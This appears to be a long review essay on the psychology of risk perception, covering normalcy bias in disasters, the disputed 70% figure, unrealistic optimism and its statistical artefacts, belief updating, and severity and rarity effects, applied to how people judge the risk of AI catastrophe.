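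Ohtake and colleagues tested some of these ideas by showing Hiroshima residents different messages about a hypothetical storm. More people said they would evacuate after reading that most past evacuees had left because others around them were leaving, and that by going they could save the lives of people close to them. The message contained no information about the chance of a landslide, so if it changed people's minds, a low probability can't have been their only reason for staying home. However, these were answers to a questionnaire, and earlier evidence from Hiroshima had shown that people's preparations can be very different from what they do in a storm.

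### Delay without a mistake about probability

Lindell and Perry have a general account of such behaviour that doesn't need normalcy bias. In *The Protective Action Decision Model* (2012) they describe what typically happens between a sign of danger and a response:

1. A person meets a cue, such as smoke or a neighbour loading a car, or receives a warning.
2. They notice it and understand it, or fail to.
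3. They form a view of the threat, of the actions open to them and of the people giving advice.
4. They decide what to do.
5. Circumstances help or hinder them. Someone without a car may decide to leave and be unable to.

People who are unsure at one of these stages tend to look for more information before moving on. When warnings are vague, they can keep asking and waiting until it is too late to leave.

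The model allows for people who misjudge the threat, but it also includes many other ways a warning can fail. Before a tornado hit Saragosa, Texas, radio stations broadcast warnings in English, which didn't reach residents who listened to Spanish-language stations. Mountains block the official weather radio signal along parts of the Oregon coast. Some warnings use words such as "hypocenter" and "millirem" that many people who hear them don't understand. All of these failures can happen without anyone misjudging how likely such warnings are to be true.

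Lindell and Perry conclude that inadequate information causes inappropriate responses more often than faulty thinking does. This is their judgment of a large body of research, not a count of cases, but it carries weight because they have worked on evacuations for decades.

Lindell accepts that people react with disbelief. He told Ripley that most people go their whole lives without a disaster, so thinking "this can't possibly be happening to me" is "the most reasonable reaction". This argument from base rates is a good one when someone hears the first odd noise, but it gets weaker with every further sign of danger.

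Some people who delay leaving neither lack information nor doubt that the disaster will come. Mawson (2005) argues that people in danger typically look for familiar people and places instead of fleeing. A father who drives across town to fetch his children before a flood will leave late, perhaps because he is sure the flood is coming.

### Telling the explanations apart

All these accounts predict delay, so we can't tell them apart by counting how many people delay. The most direct test would be to ask people for a probability when a warning arrives, before the outcome is known, and compare their answers with how often such warnings come true. Suppose one flood warning in five is followed by a flood. Residents who know this record and say 5% on average are underestimating the danger, but if they say 20% and still stay at home, they are staying for some other reason.

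Researchers could also vary the warning while the danger stays the same. Some households would hear only that a flood was coming, and others would also get a route, a deadline and the offer of a bus. If many more households in the second group left, even though both groups gave the same probability of a flood, then unclear instructions or cost had kept people from leaving. Normalcy bias would show up as low estimates among people who had received and understood a clear, credible warning.

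People sometimes flee too readily. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, more than ten times as many people evacuated as officials had advised to leave. Mileti and Peek report that 83% of the evacuees gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason for leaving. Bad information can make people too quick or too slow to flee, whereas normalcy bias can only make them too slow. The severity effect may also have contributed, since people often dread radiation and can't see it. The size of the evacuation is evidence against the view that the public always plays down danger.

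The World Trade Center surveys fall far short of the direct test because they relied on ratings, yes-or-no questions and people's memories. It is plausible that some people underestimated the danger in the first few minutes, but the surveys don't show how large that error was or whether it caused most of the delay.

### The 70% figure

Popular articles often state that 70% or 80% of people show normalcy bias in a disaster, which makes the bias look much better measured than it is. Gizmodo's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias* gives 70% without naming a study for the number, and lists *Time* magazine among its sources.

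In the *Time* article, Ripley wrote that 10% to 15% of people in a disaster stay calm and act efficiently, another 15% or less become hysterical, and the vast majority do very little. Her figures leave at least 70% in the last group. Gizmodo repeats similar figures for the calm and the hysterical, so somebody probably got the 70% figure by subtraction.

Ripley took her description of the majority, "stunned and bewildered", from the British psychologist John Leach. In *Why people ‘freeze’ in an emergency* (2004), he analysed witness testimony, survivor debriefings and official inquiries from shipwrecks and aircraft emergencies, and found that witnesses often described people freezing. Such records can show that people freeze, but they can't reliably show what percentage do, because witnesses mention what struck them and nobody counts everyone else. The 80% figure also comes from Leach. The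 Week's *The last word* describes his "Theory of 10-80-10", in which about 10% of people stay rational, 10% lose control and 80% are stunned. People sometimes cite Gizmodo for the 80% figure, but Gizmodo gives 70%.

Half a century before Leach, the psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst described the phases of behaviour in disasters in *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster* (1951). According to Jones, Harris and colleagues, in *Military Psychiatry and Disasters*, Tyhurst classed 12% to 25% of people as effective, 10% to 25% as highly agitated, and the remaining 60% to 75% as "dazed, stunned, and bewildered". Both the shares and the wording are close to Leach's, so Leach's account probably derives from Tyhurst's or shares a source with it, though this is an inference from the resemblance.

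Whatever its origin, the number doesn't measure normalcy bias, because Tyhurst was describing people at the moment of impact. Someone sitting dazed in a house that a tornado has just destroyed isn't underestimating the chance of one. Leach (2011), in *Survival psychology*, attributes freezing to a loss of working memory and control of attention under threat. He and a colleague found that parachutists' working memory was worse shortly before a jump. He suggests that this may be why some parachutists die without opening their reserve parachute, which accounts for 11% of parachuting deaths. A skydiver whose main parachute has failed is unlikely to think the danger is small.

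The 70% figure is also a doubtful measure of how many people are stunned. Dynes and Quarantelli cite a disaster study with a probability sample in which at most 14% of respondents may have shown even the early stages of this state. They add that it occurs only in the more sudden and traumatic disasters and passes within minutes or hours. After one tornado, people in and around the damaged area got between two-thirds and three-quarters of the 927 casualties to hospital within three to four hours, with almost no help from official agencies. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* (Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini, 2026) lists the belief that much of the population becomes stunned among the common but inaccurate assumptions about emergencies. Quoting the 70% as a fact about normalcy bias may therefore reflect abnormalcy bias, the mistake of thinking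 that people in disasters can't cope.

### From minutes to decades

Researchers usually arrive after a disaster has happened, which makes disbelief look worse than it is. If the 1965 flood had missed Denver, the families who doubted the warnings would have been right, and probably nobody would have interviewed them. A fair study would follow the residents of one region through every warning, including those that turned out to be false alarms. It would also have to allow for the fact that people reasonably discount warnings after many false alarms. Mileti and Peek think, however, that false alarms can improve how people handle later warnings, provided that officials explain what went wrong.

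The difference in time scale matters more for AI. A passenger in a burning aircraft has a minute or so, and shock may account for most of what they do. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a very low probability has had months or years to think about it, so an overloaded memory can't explain their judgment. More time could also let initial disbelief wear off, as it did among the Denver families, but they had a flood to convince them. If a warning is about AI twenty years from now, there may be no equally clear sign until late in that period, and a person could keep disbelieving the warning for most of it.

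The influence of other people's calm applies more easily to AI risk, because it doesn't depend on shock or haste. A person who hears that AI might cause human extinction, then sees friends, newspapers and governments carry on much as before, may take this as a sign that the warning is mistaken. Some of those others may be relying on everyone else's calm in the same way. Their calm would then be poor evidence of safety, but it wouldn't be evidence of danger, since people would also carry on if the warning were false.

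## Experiments on optimism about personal risk

Experiments can ask people how likely they think a misfortune is before it happens, whereas researchers who arrive after a flood can rarely find out how likely people had thought it was. Psychologists have run such experiments for more than forty years, mostly on personal misfortunes such as cancer and divorce, and have usually concluded that people are too optimistic about themselves. Harris and colleagues quote Daniel Kahneman, who called optimism "the most significant of the cognitive biases". If he is right, it might also lead people to underestimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. But critics argue that the most popular way of measuring this bias would find it even in people who are not biased.

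### Weinstein's comparison

In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates'. On average, they thought themselves more likely than their classmates to experience good events, such as owning a home, and less likely to experience bad ones, such as developing a drinking problem. Two years later Weinstein asked 100 students about 45 health and safety hazards. On average, they rated their own risk significantly below their peers' for 34 of them.

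Researchers can use this method without knowing anyone's true risk. A typical question asks how likely you are to get heart disease compared with the average student of your age and sex, and the answers run from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). Any one student may have a good reason to answer −2. But the risks of all students must average to the average risk, so a group mean below zero seems to prove that some of them are wrong, though not which ones.

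Weinstein suspected that students thought of the factors in their own favour and forgot that other people had just as many. To test this, he asked one group of students to list what they thought affected their own chances of eight events, then had a second group read the lists. The second group showed less optimism about those events, though still some.

### How unbiased people can look optimistic

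In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (2011), Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn objected that unbiased people can also produce a group mean below zero. They identified three statistical artefacts, or ways the method itself creates the appearance of a bias.

One is *scale attenuation*. Imagine an event that strikes 5% of people, and suppose that everyone knows their own fate. The 95% who are safe answer −1, for "a little less likely than average". The other 5% answer +3, the highest number available. The group mean is

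0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.80.

To bring the mean up to zero, the unlucky 5% would have to answer +19, which the scale doesn't allow, so a researcher would report optimism even though nobody is biased. Real people don't know their fates, but a weaker form of the artefact remains if they know something relevant, such as a family history of the disease, and use it sensibly. Harris and colleagues cite an experiment in which people looked less optimistic on a scale from −100 to +100 than on one from −4 to +4.

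*Minority undersampling* can occur even on an unlimited scale. A random sample of 100 people should contain five future victims on average, but it will contain fewer than five about 44% of the time and more than five only 38% of the time. In a sample of 20, which should contain one, the figures are 36% and 26%. Samples with too many victims miss the expected number by more on average, so the errors would cancel over many studies, but any single study is more likely to err toward apparent optimism.

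The remaining artefact is *base rate regression*. People tend to overestimate how common rare events are, partly because a guess about a 5% event can be at most 5 points too low but up to 95 points too high. Suppose an event happens to 5% of people but everyone thinks it happens to 20%, and that 80% of future victims carry a certain gene, compared with 20% of everyone else. A carrier who reasons correctly from the 20% figure will put their own risk at 50%, and a non-carrier will say about 6%. Only 23% of people are carriers, so the average estimate of one's own risk is 16%. These people look optimistic because 16% is lower than the 20% they assign to the average person, but they are overestimating their own risk by a factor of about three.

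All three artefacts get stronger as events get rarer, so asking people about rare good events can distinguish the artefacts from real optimism. Most people will never experience a given rare good event, so the artefacts should make people look pessimistic about it. Real optimists would rate themselves more likely than others to experience it.

### Looking for optimism without the artefacts

Harris and colleagues ran this test in the first of their five studies, published in 2017. They asked 102 female students at Cardiff University about 40 events, many from Weinstein's list, but made the good events rarer. For example, "living past 80" became "living past 90". On a scale from −5 to +5, the students rated their chances of bad events as below average (a mean of −0.32), as Weinstein's students had. They also rated their chances of good events as below average (−0.46).

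The perceived frequency of an event explained 58% of the variation between events, while its perceived desirability explained none. The students' lowest rating for an undesirable event was for marrying a film star (−1.84), and their lowest for a desirable event was for marrying a millionaire (−1.52), though they considered both close to neutral. It is much simpler to explain both ratings by the students' belief that such marriages are rare than to infer, as Weinstein's method would, that they were very optimistic about avoiding the first and very pessimistic about the second.

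Kruger (2004), in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, had found a similar pattern and argued that people notice that a rare event is unlikely to happen to them but don't give enough weight to how unlikely it is to happen to others. This would be a real mistake, but not one caused by hoping for the best. Harris and colleagues did not try to separate this explanation from the artefacts.

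In their other four studies, some participants judged the probability that something would happen to them, and others judged the same thing for another person or city, so nobody compared themselves with anyone. Both groups had the same information, so lower estimates for oneself would have indicated optimism.

| Participants | Outcome to judge | Lower for oneself? | Higher when the outcome was bad? |
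|---|---|---|---|
| 96 students | Getting a hospital bed contaminated with a deadly virus | No | Not tested |
| 389 US adults online | Losing $100 at dice; poison reaching a city's water | No | Yes |
| 200 people on a London campus | Losing £5 by drawing a red counter | No | Yes |
| 240 people on the same campus (189 analysed) | The same, after signing a form saying the £5 was theirs | No, it was higher | No |

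In the hospital study, participants saw a grid in which black squares stood for contaminated beds, and estimated the chance that they, or a fellow student called Sarah, would get one. Their estimates were slightly but not significantly higher for themselves than for Sarah. In the online study, the results were about ten times more probable under a model without optimism than under one with it.

Two of the studies found a severity effect. In the first counter study, the player had to draw four times from a bag of six counters, one of them red, putting the counter back after each draw. The experimenter told some participants that they were about to play and asked the others about another player. On average, participants put the chance of drawing the red counter at least once at 45.7% when doing so would cost the player £5, and at 37.2% when it would cost nothing. The effect did not appear in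 the second counter study, and Harris and colleagues attributed its absence to random variation between samples.

The correct answer is 52%, so both groups' answers were too low, and the severity effect brought people closer to the truth. In the dice task, people overestimated. The chance of throwing at least two sixes in four throws is 13%, and the average answer was about 23%. A severity effect can therefore occur both in people who underestimate a risk and in people who overestimate it. The underestimate in the counter game doesn't look like optimism, because the people with nothing at stake gave the lowest answers. They probably found the calculation difficult.

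### What the defenders say

Weinstein and three colleagues replied to Harris and Hahn in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013). They separated absolute optimism, measured against the facts, from comparative optimism, measured against other people, and noted that either kind can be found in an individual or in a group. They argued that the criticisms apply mainly to comparative optimism in groups, and that even there they are less serious than they seem. Harris and colleagues accept the distinction but point out that most research on optimism studies comparative optimism in groups. They also think the evidence for the other kinds is overstated.

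Simmons and Massey (2012) call the statistical critique "navigable" because people are still optimistic when they predict the outcome of an event they can't control. Someone who predicts whether a football team will win isn't comparing themselves with anyone, so none of the three artefacts can arise.

The artefacts also don't easily explain the answers of the Virginia newlyweds, whose median estimate of their own chance of divorce was 0%. The newlyweds gave probabilities instead of points on a scale, and the artefacts fade when an event happens to about half of all people. Even the Cardiff students seem to have felt unusually safe from divorce. They thought about a third of their classmates would get cancer and about a third would divorce within five years of marrying. Yet they rated their own chance of cancer slightly above average (+0.34) and their own chance of an early divorce well below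 average (−1.25).

Control may account for much of this difference, since people think they can do more about their marriage than about cancer. Harris and colleagues argue that being more optimistic about risks one can control can be rational. Non-smokers are less likely than average to get lung cancer, because the average includes smokers. But this argument holds only for people who have already taken the precaution, and a newlywed who intends to be a good spouse has not yet done much to avoid divorce.

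The experiments are also limited because four of the five studies gave people all the information they needed to work out the answer. Outside the laboratory, people choose what to read and whom to ask, and an optimist might avoid bad news altogether. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't test this. Someone who stops reading an article about AI risk after the first paragraph could underestimate the risk even if they reason well from what they have read.

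### Good news and bad news

In 2011 Tali Sharot and colleagues proposed that people can stay optimistic despite the facts because they take in good news more readily than bad. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) describes the original experiment. Participants estimated their own chance of experiencing each of 80 misfortunes, saw how often it happened to people like them, and later estimated their chance again. A figure of 30% for burglary was good news to someone who had estimated 40% and bad news to someone who had estimated 20%. On average, people changed their estimates more after good news than after bad.

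Harris and Hahn also criticised this finding. Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argue that it is another statistical artefact. One problem is that the task can misclassify good news as bad. Garrett and Sharot give the example of a person who thinks their own chance of being robbed is 10% and the average person's is 40%, and then learns that the average is really 30%. This is good news, but the task classifies it as bad because 30% is higher than 10%.

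This person thinks their odds of being robbed (1 to 9) are a sixth of the average person's (2 to 3). If they still think so after learning the true average, they should lower their estimate of their own risk from 10% to 6.7%. The task would then record a correct response to good news as a move in the wrong direction after bad news. Shah and colleagues simulated ideal reasoners and ran five experiments, which they analysed with several techniques. They found no evidence of optimistic updating, but concede that every available technique has important weaknesses.

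Garrett and Sharot make three replies:

- Two earlier studies had also asked people to estimate the average person's risk. When the researchers used those estimates to sort good news from bad, the bias remained.
- Nearly all the ideal reasoners in the simulation thought their own risk was below average, and correct reasoning does produce larger changes after good news in such people. Real participants in one of Garrett and Sharot's own datasets showed no such tendency on the measure that matters for the simulation.
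- Shah and colleagues had found the reverse pattern for good events, as an artefact would predict, but some of those events were nearly certain. Almost everyone will attend a friend's birthday party at some point, so people start near 100% and good news can't raise their estimate.

They then ran a new experiment with 54 everyday events that might happen in the next month, such as an argument with a relative. They had surveyed 227 other people to find out how common each event was, and chose events whose frequencies centred on 50% so that estimates had equal room to move in either direction. For bad events, the 142 participants moved their estimates an average of 10.7 points toward the true figure after good news and 6.6 after bad news. For good events, the averages were 8.7 and 7.8.

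This is fairly strong evidence that people without depression respond unequally to good and bad news in this task. It's weaker evidence about the public as a whole, because Garrett and Sharot excluded 56 of their 200 recruits for possible depression. In *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (2022), Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues found that healthy people changed their estimates of bad events more after good news than after bad news, but people with depression did not. An average over everyone would therefore show a smaller bias.

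The result from Hobbs and colleagues is notable because Punit Shah, the lead critic from 2016, co-wrote the paper. But it doesn't establish what causes the pattern. If people with depression tend to think their own risks are above average, the critics' arithmetic also predicts that they will look less optimistic.

Researchers can test whether biased updating reflects optimism or a statistical artifact by using events that people don't much care about. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, did this with 300 people in three experiments and still found seemingly biased updating, which optimism can't explain. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, tried to replicate the result with 100 people and events such as buying laundry detergent, and found no bias. They add that the effect in Burton's data mostly vanished after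 the first experiment. However, one of the four measures in their own table still shows a bias when all of Burton's experiments are combined.

The two groups have argued for years without agreeing on a fair test, so the cause of the pattern remains uncertain. Even if the pattern reflects real optimism, it doesn't seem to affect every kind of judgment. *Belief updating*, an economics experiment on purely financial information, found no difference in how people responded to good and bad news, and their average response was close to the mathematically correct one.

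### When everyone shares one fate

Comparative optimism has no equivalent for human extinction, because everyone faces the same risk. On Weinstein's scale, everyone should answer zero, whether they think extinction is impossible or nearly certain. The comparison is meaningful only for catastrophes with survivors, since people can then imagine being among them.

Absolute optimism about extinction is possible. If the evidence supported a 10% risk and everyone said 1%, they would all be underestimating it, but Weinstein's method would not detect the error. Evidence of comparative optimism can't establish absolute optimism, though. In the gene example, people seemed optimistic compared with others but greatly overestimated their own risk.

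Studies of widely shared dangers give some idea of how people judge their own risk when they have less room to compare themselves favourably with others. Mondino, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2020), in *Public perceptions of multiple risks during the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 4,154 people in Italy and Sweden about nine hazards. In both countries, people expected floods and wildfires to do less damage to themselves than to others. Mondino and colleagues report no such gap for climate change. The questions were about damage rather than probability. The gap also need not be a bias, since someone who lives on a hill is right to expect less harm from a flood.

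A pandemic falls in between, because it reaches everyone but doesn't infect everyone. *Are People Optimistically Biased about the Risk of COVID-19 Infection?* reports that, after the initial stage of the epidemic in Europe, the share of participants who were comparative optimists about infection ranged from 49% in Switzerland to 63% in Italy. Some of them presumably had good reasons, such as working from home.

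Unequal responses to good and bad news could affect beliefs about extinction, because they don't depend on comparing oneself with others. The first study in *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* tested 109 people and found no significant difference between their responses to good and bad news. About 43% gave more weight to good news and 48% gave more weight to bad news. Of the experiments by Harris and colleagues, the closest to a shared catastrophe involved poisoned water that would kill thousands of people. Americans judged the poisoning no less likely when it threatened their own city than when it threatened a European one. They also judged contamination more likely when the substance was poisonous than when it was harmless. This is some evidence against a general tendency to play down disasters that would include oneself, though the participants knew the danger was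 imaginary.

Research on when comparative optimism is strongest applies only indirectly to AI risk. *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions* reports that people show less of it about events outside their control and events they have already experienced. This would suggest less optimism about an AI catastrophe because hardly anyone can do much personally to prevent one, but more because nobody has lived through one.

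Living through a disaster may also change how people judge other risks. In *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues (2025) gave the good-news task to 58 people outside the pandemic and 65 during it. Those tested outside it gave more weight to good news than to bad, while those tested during it weighed the two about equally. People who have only read about AI catastrophe are more like the group tested outside the pandemic. But the groups were small and the task measured beliefs about personal misfortunes, so the results don't justify concluding that the same people underestimate the risk of extinction.

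## Experiments on severity, rarity and imagination

The good-news experiments used ordinary misfortunes, such as burglary. Extinction is far worse, and people may judge it more likely for that reason alone. Real events are a poor test of this severity effect, because very bad events also tend to be rare, and people overestimate the chance of rare events of all kinds. Harris's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (2009), discusses radiographers who overestimated the chance that a lesion was a malignant tumour. They may have done so because such tumours are dreadful, or only because they are rare.

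### The poisoned orchard

In their 2009 experiments, Harris and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a story and showing everyone the true probability. All participants saw the same three grids, each with 2,236 coloured cells standing for the apple trees in an orchard. Grey trees had good apples and yellow trees had bad ones. Yellow cells made up less than 5% of one grid, half of another and more than 90% of the third. Some participants read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous, and others that they were merely sour. Counting the cells would have taken far too long, so participants estimated the chance that the farmer's young daughter would pick a bad apple if she chose a tree at random.

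The thesis reports seven studies of this kind. The differences below, in percentage points, follow from its test statistics.

| Story | People analysed | Comparison | Difference in average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 73 | Poisonous or sour apples | About 5 points |
| Orchard, repeated | 100 | Poisonous or sour apples | About 3 points |
| Orchard, new colours and probabilities | 227 | Poisonous or sour apples | About 3 points |
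| Falling bomb | 61 | City or empty fields | Not significant |
| Falling bomb, with a grid | 110 | City or empty fields | Not significant |
| Poisoned orchard | 192 | Farmer can or can't act | About 3 points |
| Falling aircraft debris | 205 | Town or wasteland | Significant only if someone could act |

In all three comparisons of poisonous and sour apples, people thought the daughter was more likely to pick a bad apple when it would kill her. This is good evidence that the effect is real, but the effect is small. Severity explained 9% of the variation between participants in the first study, 4% in the repeat and 2% in the version with new colours. A rise from 50% to 55% multiplies the odds by about 1.2.

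In this task, rarity inflated people's estimates much more than severity did. When yellow cells made up less than 5% of the grid, even those who read about sour apples gave an average estimate of 13%, at least 2.8 times the correct odds.

### When nobody can act

The bomb story had a far worse possible outcome. A pilot running out of fuel has to drop a bomb over a landscape with a river through it. Depending on the version, a bomb that misses the river either explodes harmlessly in empty fields or kills everyone in a city. People's estimates of the chance of a miss were about the same in both versions. Harris thought the picture's layout might explain this and added a grid to make it more like the orchard, but again found no severity effect.

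Harris's explanation is that severity affects a probability estimate only when somebody could still act on the estimate. Suppose a colleague is hospitalized with meningitis. If you overestimate your own chance of having caught it, you lose an afternoon at the doctor's, but if you underestimate it, you may ignore the early symptoms and die, so it is safer to guess high. With a cold, there is little to lose either way. In the bomb story, an estimate can't help anyone because the bomb will fall whatever people think.

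To test this, Harris kept the apples poisonous and changed what the farmer could do. Some participants read that he had run out of ways to keep his daughter away from the trees. Others read that he was considering an electric fence and wanted their estimate to help him decide. The second group's estimates were about 3 points higher. Fear is a poor explanation for the difference, since people usually feel more afraid when they have less control.

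In the debris story, the air force was choosing a training site, and wreckage might land on a town or on wasteland. Severity raised the estimates when the air force could still choose another site, but not when it had no alternative. The overall test of whether control changed the size of the severity effect wasn't significant, so this is weaker support than it seems. The first bomb study was small, with a margin of error of more than five points either way, so it can't rule out an effect as large as the one in the orchard story. The 2009 paper left out both bomb studies.

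Harris also considers whether people believe their inflated estimates or only report them to be safe. He cites an experiment by Bottom and Paese in which pairs of people bargained over a used truck and privately wrote down what they thought the other side's limit was. Their guesses were too optimistic, even though the other side never saw them and they had nothing to gain by misreporting. When both sides revealed their limits afterward, some people decided that their opponents were lying. This suggests that the consequences of a mistake can change what people believe, at least in a negotiation like this one.

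Weber (1994) had already proposed in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* that people lean toward the less harmful error. If so, severity should have no effect on estimates when both errors are equally harmful, and should lower them when guessing too high is more harmful. For example, an engineer whose false alarm would close a busy bridge might lean toward thinking the bridge sound. The account predicts that people will inflate their estimates of AI risk if they think someone can still prevent a catastrophe and will use those estimates to decide how, but not if they think nothing can be done.

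### A slight chance of something terrible

Experts often describe risks in words, and a risk's severity can change how people interpret those words. Weber describes an experiment with Denis Hilton in which people assigned probabilities to phrases such as "a slight chance". Most gave a higher probability to a slight chance of stomach trouble than to a slight chance of skin cancer, because stomach trouble is more common. But people who thought they were equally likely to get either condition gave the higher probability to skin cancer.

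For most people, rarity lowered the number more than severity raised it. This isn't evidence of deflation, because it is reasonable to consider base rates when interpreting a vague phrase.

Harris points out that Weber and Hilton found a reliable severity effect only in one set of medical scenarios, where the most severe outcome involved a decision about a flu shot that might have life-threatening side effects. That fits the idea that severity matters when people can act. In 2011 Adam Harris and Adam Corner reported further experiments with statements about environmental risks. People again took the same words to mean higher probabilities when the outcome was severe.

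People can be right to read a higher probability into a word like "possibly". Doctors sometimes use it to soften bad news, and a patient who allows for this will rightly infer that the bad outcome is more likely than the word suggests. Similarly, if an AI researcher calls extinction "unlikely", some readers may suspect understatement and infer a higher probability than the researcher had in mind.

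### Why terrible outcomes come to mind

The severity effect may arise because people guess high to be safe, or because terrible outcomes come to mind too often. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, assume that people judge a risky action by imagining a few of its possible outcomes. If each outcome came to mind only as often as its probability warranted, people would often overlook disasters. Someone considering Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver would have to imagine 51 rounds to be 99.99% sure of thinking of death at least once. They would have to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have a 50% chance of considering a one-in-a-million disaster.

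Lieder and colleagues propose that people use *utility-weighted sampling* instead. An outcome comes to mind in proportion to its probability multiplied by its extremity, meaning how far it is from what the person ordinarily expects. Death then comes to mind almost every time someone thinks about Russian roulette, and thinking of it once is enough to make them decline to play.

As an illustration, take an outcome with a 1% probability, and give the ordinary alternative an extremity of 1.

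| Extremity of the 1% outcome | Share of thoughts it takes up |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

In the model, people partly correct for this by giving extreme outcomes less weight once they have thought of them. The correction works better the more outcomes they imagine. Someone who imagines only one can't correct at all, because they have nothing to weigh it against. People who think only briefly about an extreme risk should therefore overestimate it most.

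Lieder and colleagues asked people how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015 and how extreme each event was, then analysed 78 people's answers. The more extreme an event seemed, the more people tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46 (1 would be a perfect match). They overestimated the frequency of murder by a factor of 159, fatal accidents by a factor of 35 and suicide by a factor of 9, but underestimated that of traffic tickets by about 10%.

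But murder is also far rarer than a traffic ticket, so Harris's objection to the radiographer study applies here too. Serious injury or illness is much more common than murder, and people rated it nearly as extreme (85 out of 100, against 93). They didn't overestimate how common it is. Their average estimate was about 22% too low, though not statistically significantly different from the true figure. Rarity may therefore account for a good part of the correlation.

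### From one apple to extinction

None of these experiments used human extinction as the outcome. The worst outcome they used was the death of everyone in a city. The severity effect didn't appear for that outcome, though it did in the 2017 experiment about a city's poisoned water.

Each severity experiment compared only two levels, such as poisonous and sour, so the results can't show whether the effect grows, levels off or reverses as outcomes get worse. The effect appeared for one child and not for a city, but the farmer could act and the pilot couldn't. This difference in control means the results don't establish that the effect disappears above a certain number of deaths. A better experiment would keep the degree of control the same and vary the number of deaths from one to a thousand, a million and everybody.

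Utility-weighted sampling does make a prediction. In the approximation that Lieder and colleagues derive, the proportion by which people overestimate an event's frequency is

(1/*s*) × (*c* − 1/*e*),

where *s* is the number of outcomes a person imagines, *e* is the event's extremity and *c* is a constant. As *e* grows, 1/*e* shrinks toward zero and the overestimate approaches a ceiling of *c*/*s*. The table shows the same pattern, because an outcome that already takes up 99% of a person's thoughts has little room to take up more. If the model is right, extinction should inflate estimates only slightly more than a lesser disaster that already dominates people's thoughts.

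This assumes that people think of extinction at all. In the part of the model about learning from experience, an extreme event comes to mind easily because living through it left a strong memory, but nobody has a memory of human extinction.

### What is hard to picture

When people have no memory of an event, how easily they can imagine it may affect how likely it seems. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this idea in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985). Students read about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read the same description, those who also imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more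 likely to catch the disease, and those who tried to imagine having the hard ones thought they were less likely to.

A person asked to imagine an AI catastrophe may struggle in the same way. "AI systems gradually take over the economy and people lose control" is hard to picture, and that difficulty could make it seem improbable even though it isn't evidence about the danger. A film about killer robots provides a vivid scene, which could make that version seem too likely. The experiment therefore supports the view that people underestimate the probability of vague scenarios and overestimate that of vivid ones. However, it concerned a disease with a few symptoms, and we can only guess whether the effect is as strong for a complicated story about the future.

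### Learning from experience

People also learn about risks from experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues describe how parents and doctors might disagree about a childhood vaccine. Parents can read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after vaccination. Doctors know the same figure, but they have also vaccinated many children and may never have seen a seizure. Parents may therefore give the rare event more weight than doctors do.

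Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel six choices between gambles. Half read the probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each one as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making a single choice for real money. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. Among students who read the probabilities, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who clicked. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

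Much of this is due to small samples. Students typically clicked about 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than expected. In the problem with a 10% chance of winning 32 points, 18 of 25 students never saw the prize. Rarer events are even easier to miss. A person who draws seven times from a gamble with a 1% chance of disaster will see no disaster 93% of the time.

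If the students hadn't seen the rare event, their low estimates may have fitted their evidence, and there would be no deflation. But seven safe draws don't justify an estimate of zero. Someone who began by thinking every probability equally likely should estimate the chance of a loss on the next draw at 1 in 9, or about 11%. It would be a mistake to treat "I haven't seen it" as "it doesn't happen". Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error explains the difference between experience and description, but Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, contend that people underweight rare events more than sampling error can explain.

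This matters for AI because people learn about it both by using it and by reading about it. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has thousands of experiences in which nothing terrible happened, and may come to feel that nothing terrible will. Those experiences are good evidence about today's chatbots but weak evidence about more powerful systems. Someone who has mostly read about the risk is more like the students who saw the probabilities, who chose as if rare events were more likely than they were. However, the experiment measured choices rather than beliefs, and the rare loss was 64 cents.

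### The bigger the prize, the longer the odds

In many parts of life, a large payoff is a sign of a low probability. Pleskac and Hertwig (2014), in *Ecologically Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, found this pattern in several kinds of real gamble. In 34,443 bets on British horse races, horses that paid more won less often. Among 285 psychology and psychiatry journals, those with more-cited articles tended to accept a smaller share of submissions (a correlation of −0.26). For dairy farmers, semen from the bulls whose daughters promise the most profit tends to be less likely to produce a pregnancy.

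Pleskac and Hertwig suggest that people guess probabilities they don't know by assuming that bigger prizes are less likely. In their rule of thumb, the chance of winning is the cost of playing divided by the total prize. If a ticket costs $2, a $4 prize suggests a 50% chance and a $20 prize suggests 10%. They offered each of 138 students a gamble with a $2 fee and one of four prizes ($2.50, $4, $10 or $20), and asked them to guess how many of 100 marbles would win. Students offered bigger prizes expected fewer winning marbles, the opposite of what wishful thinking would produce.

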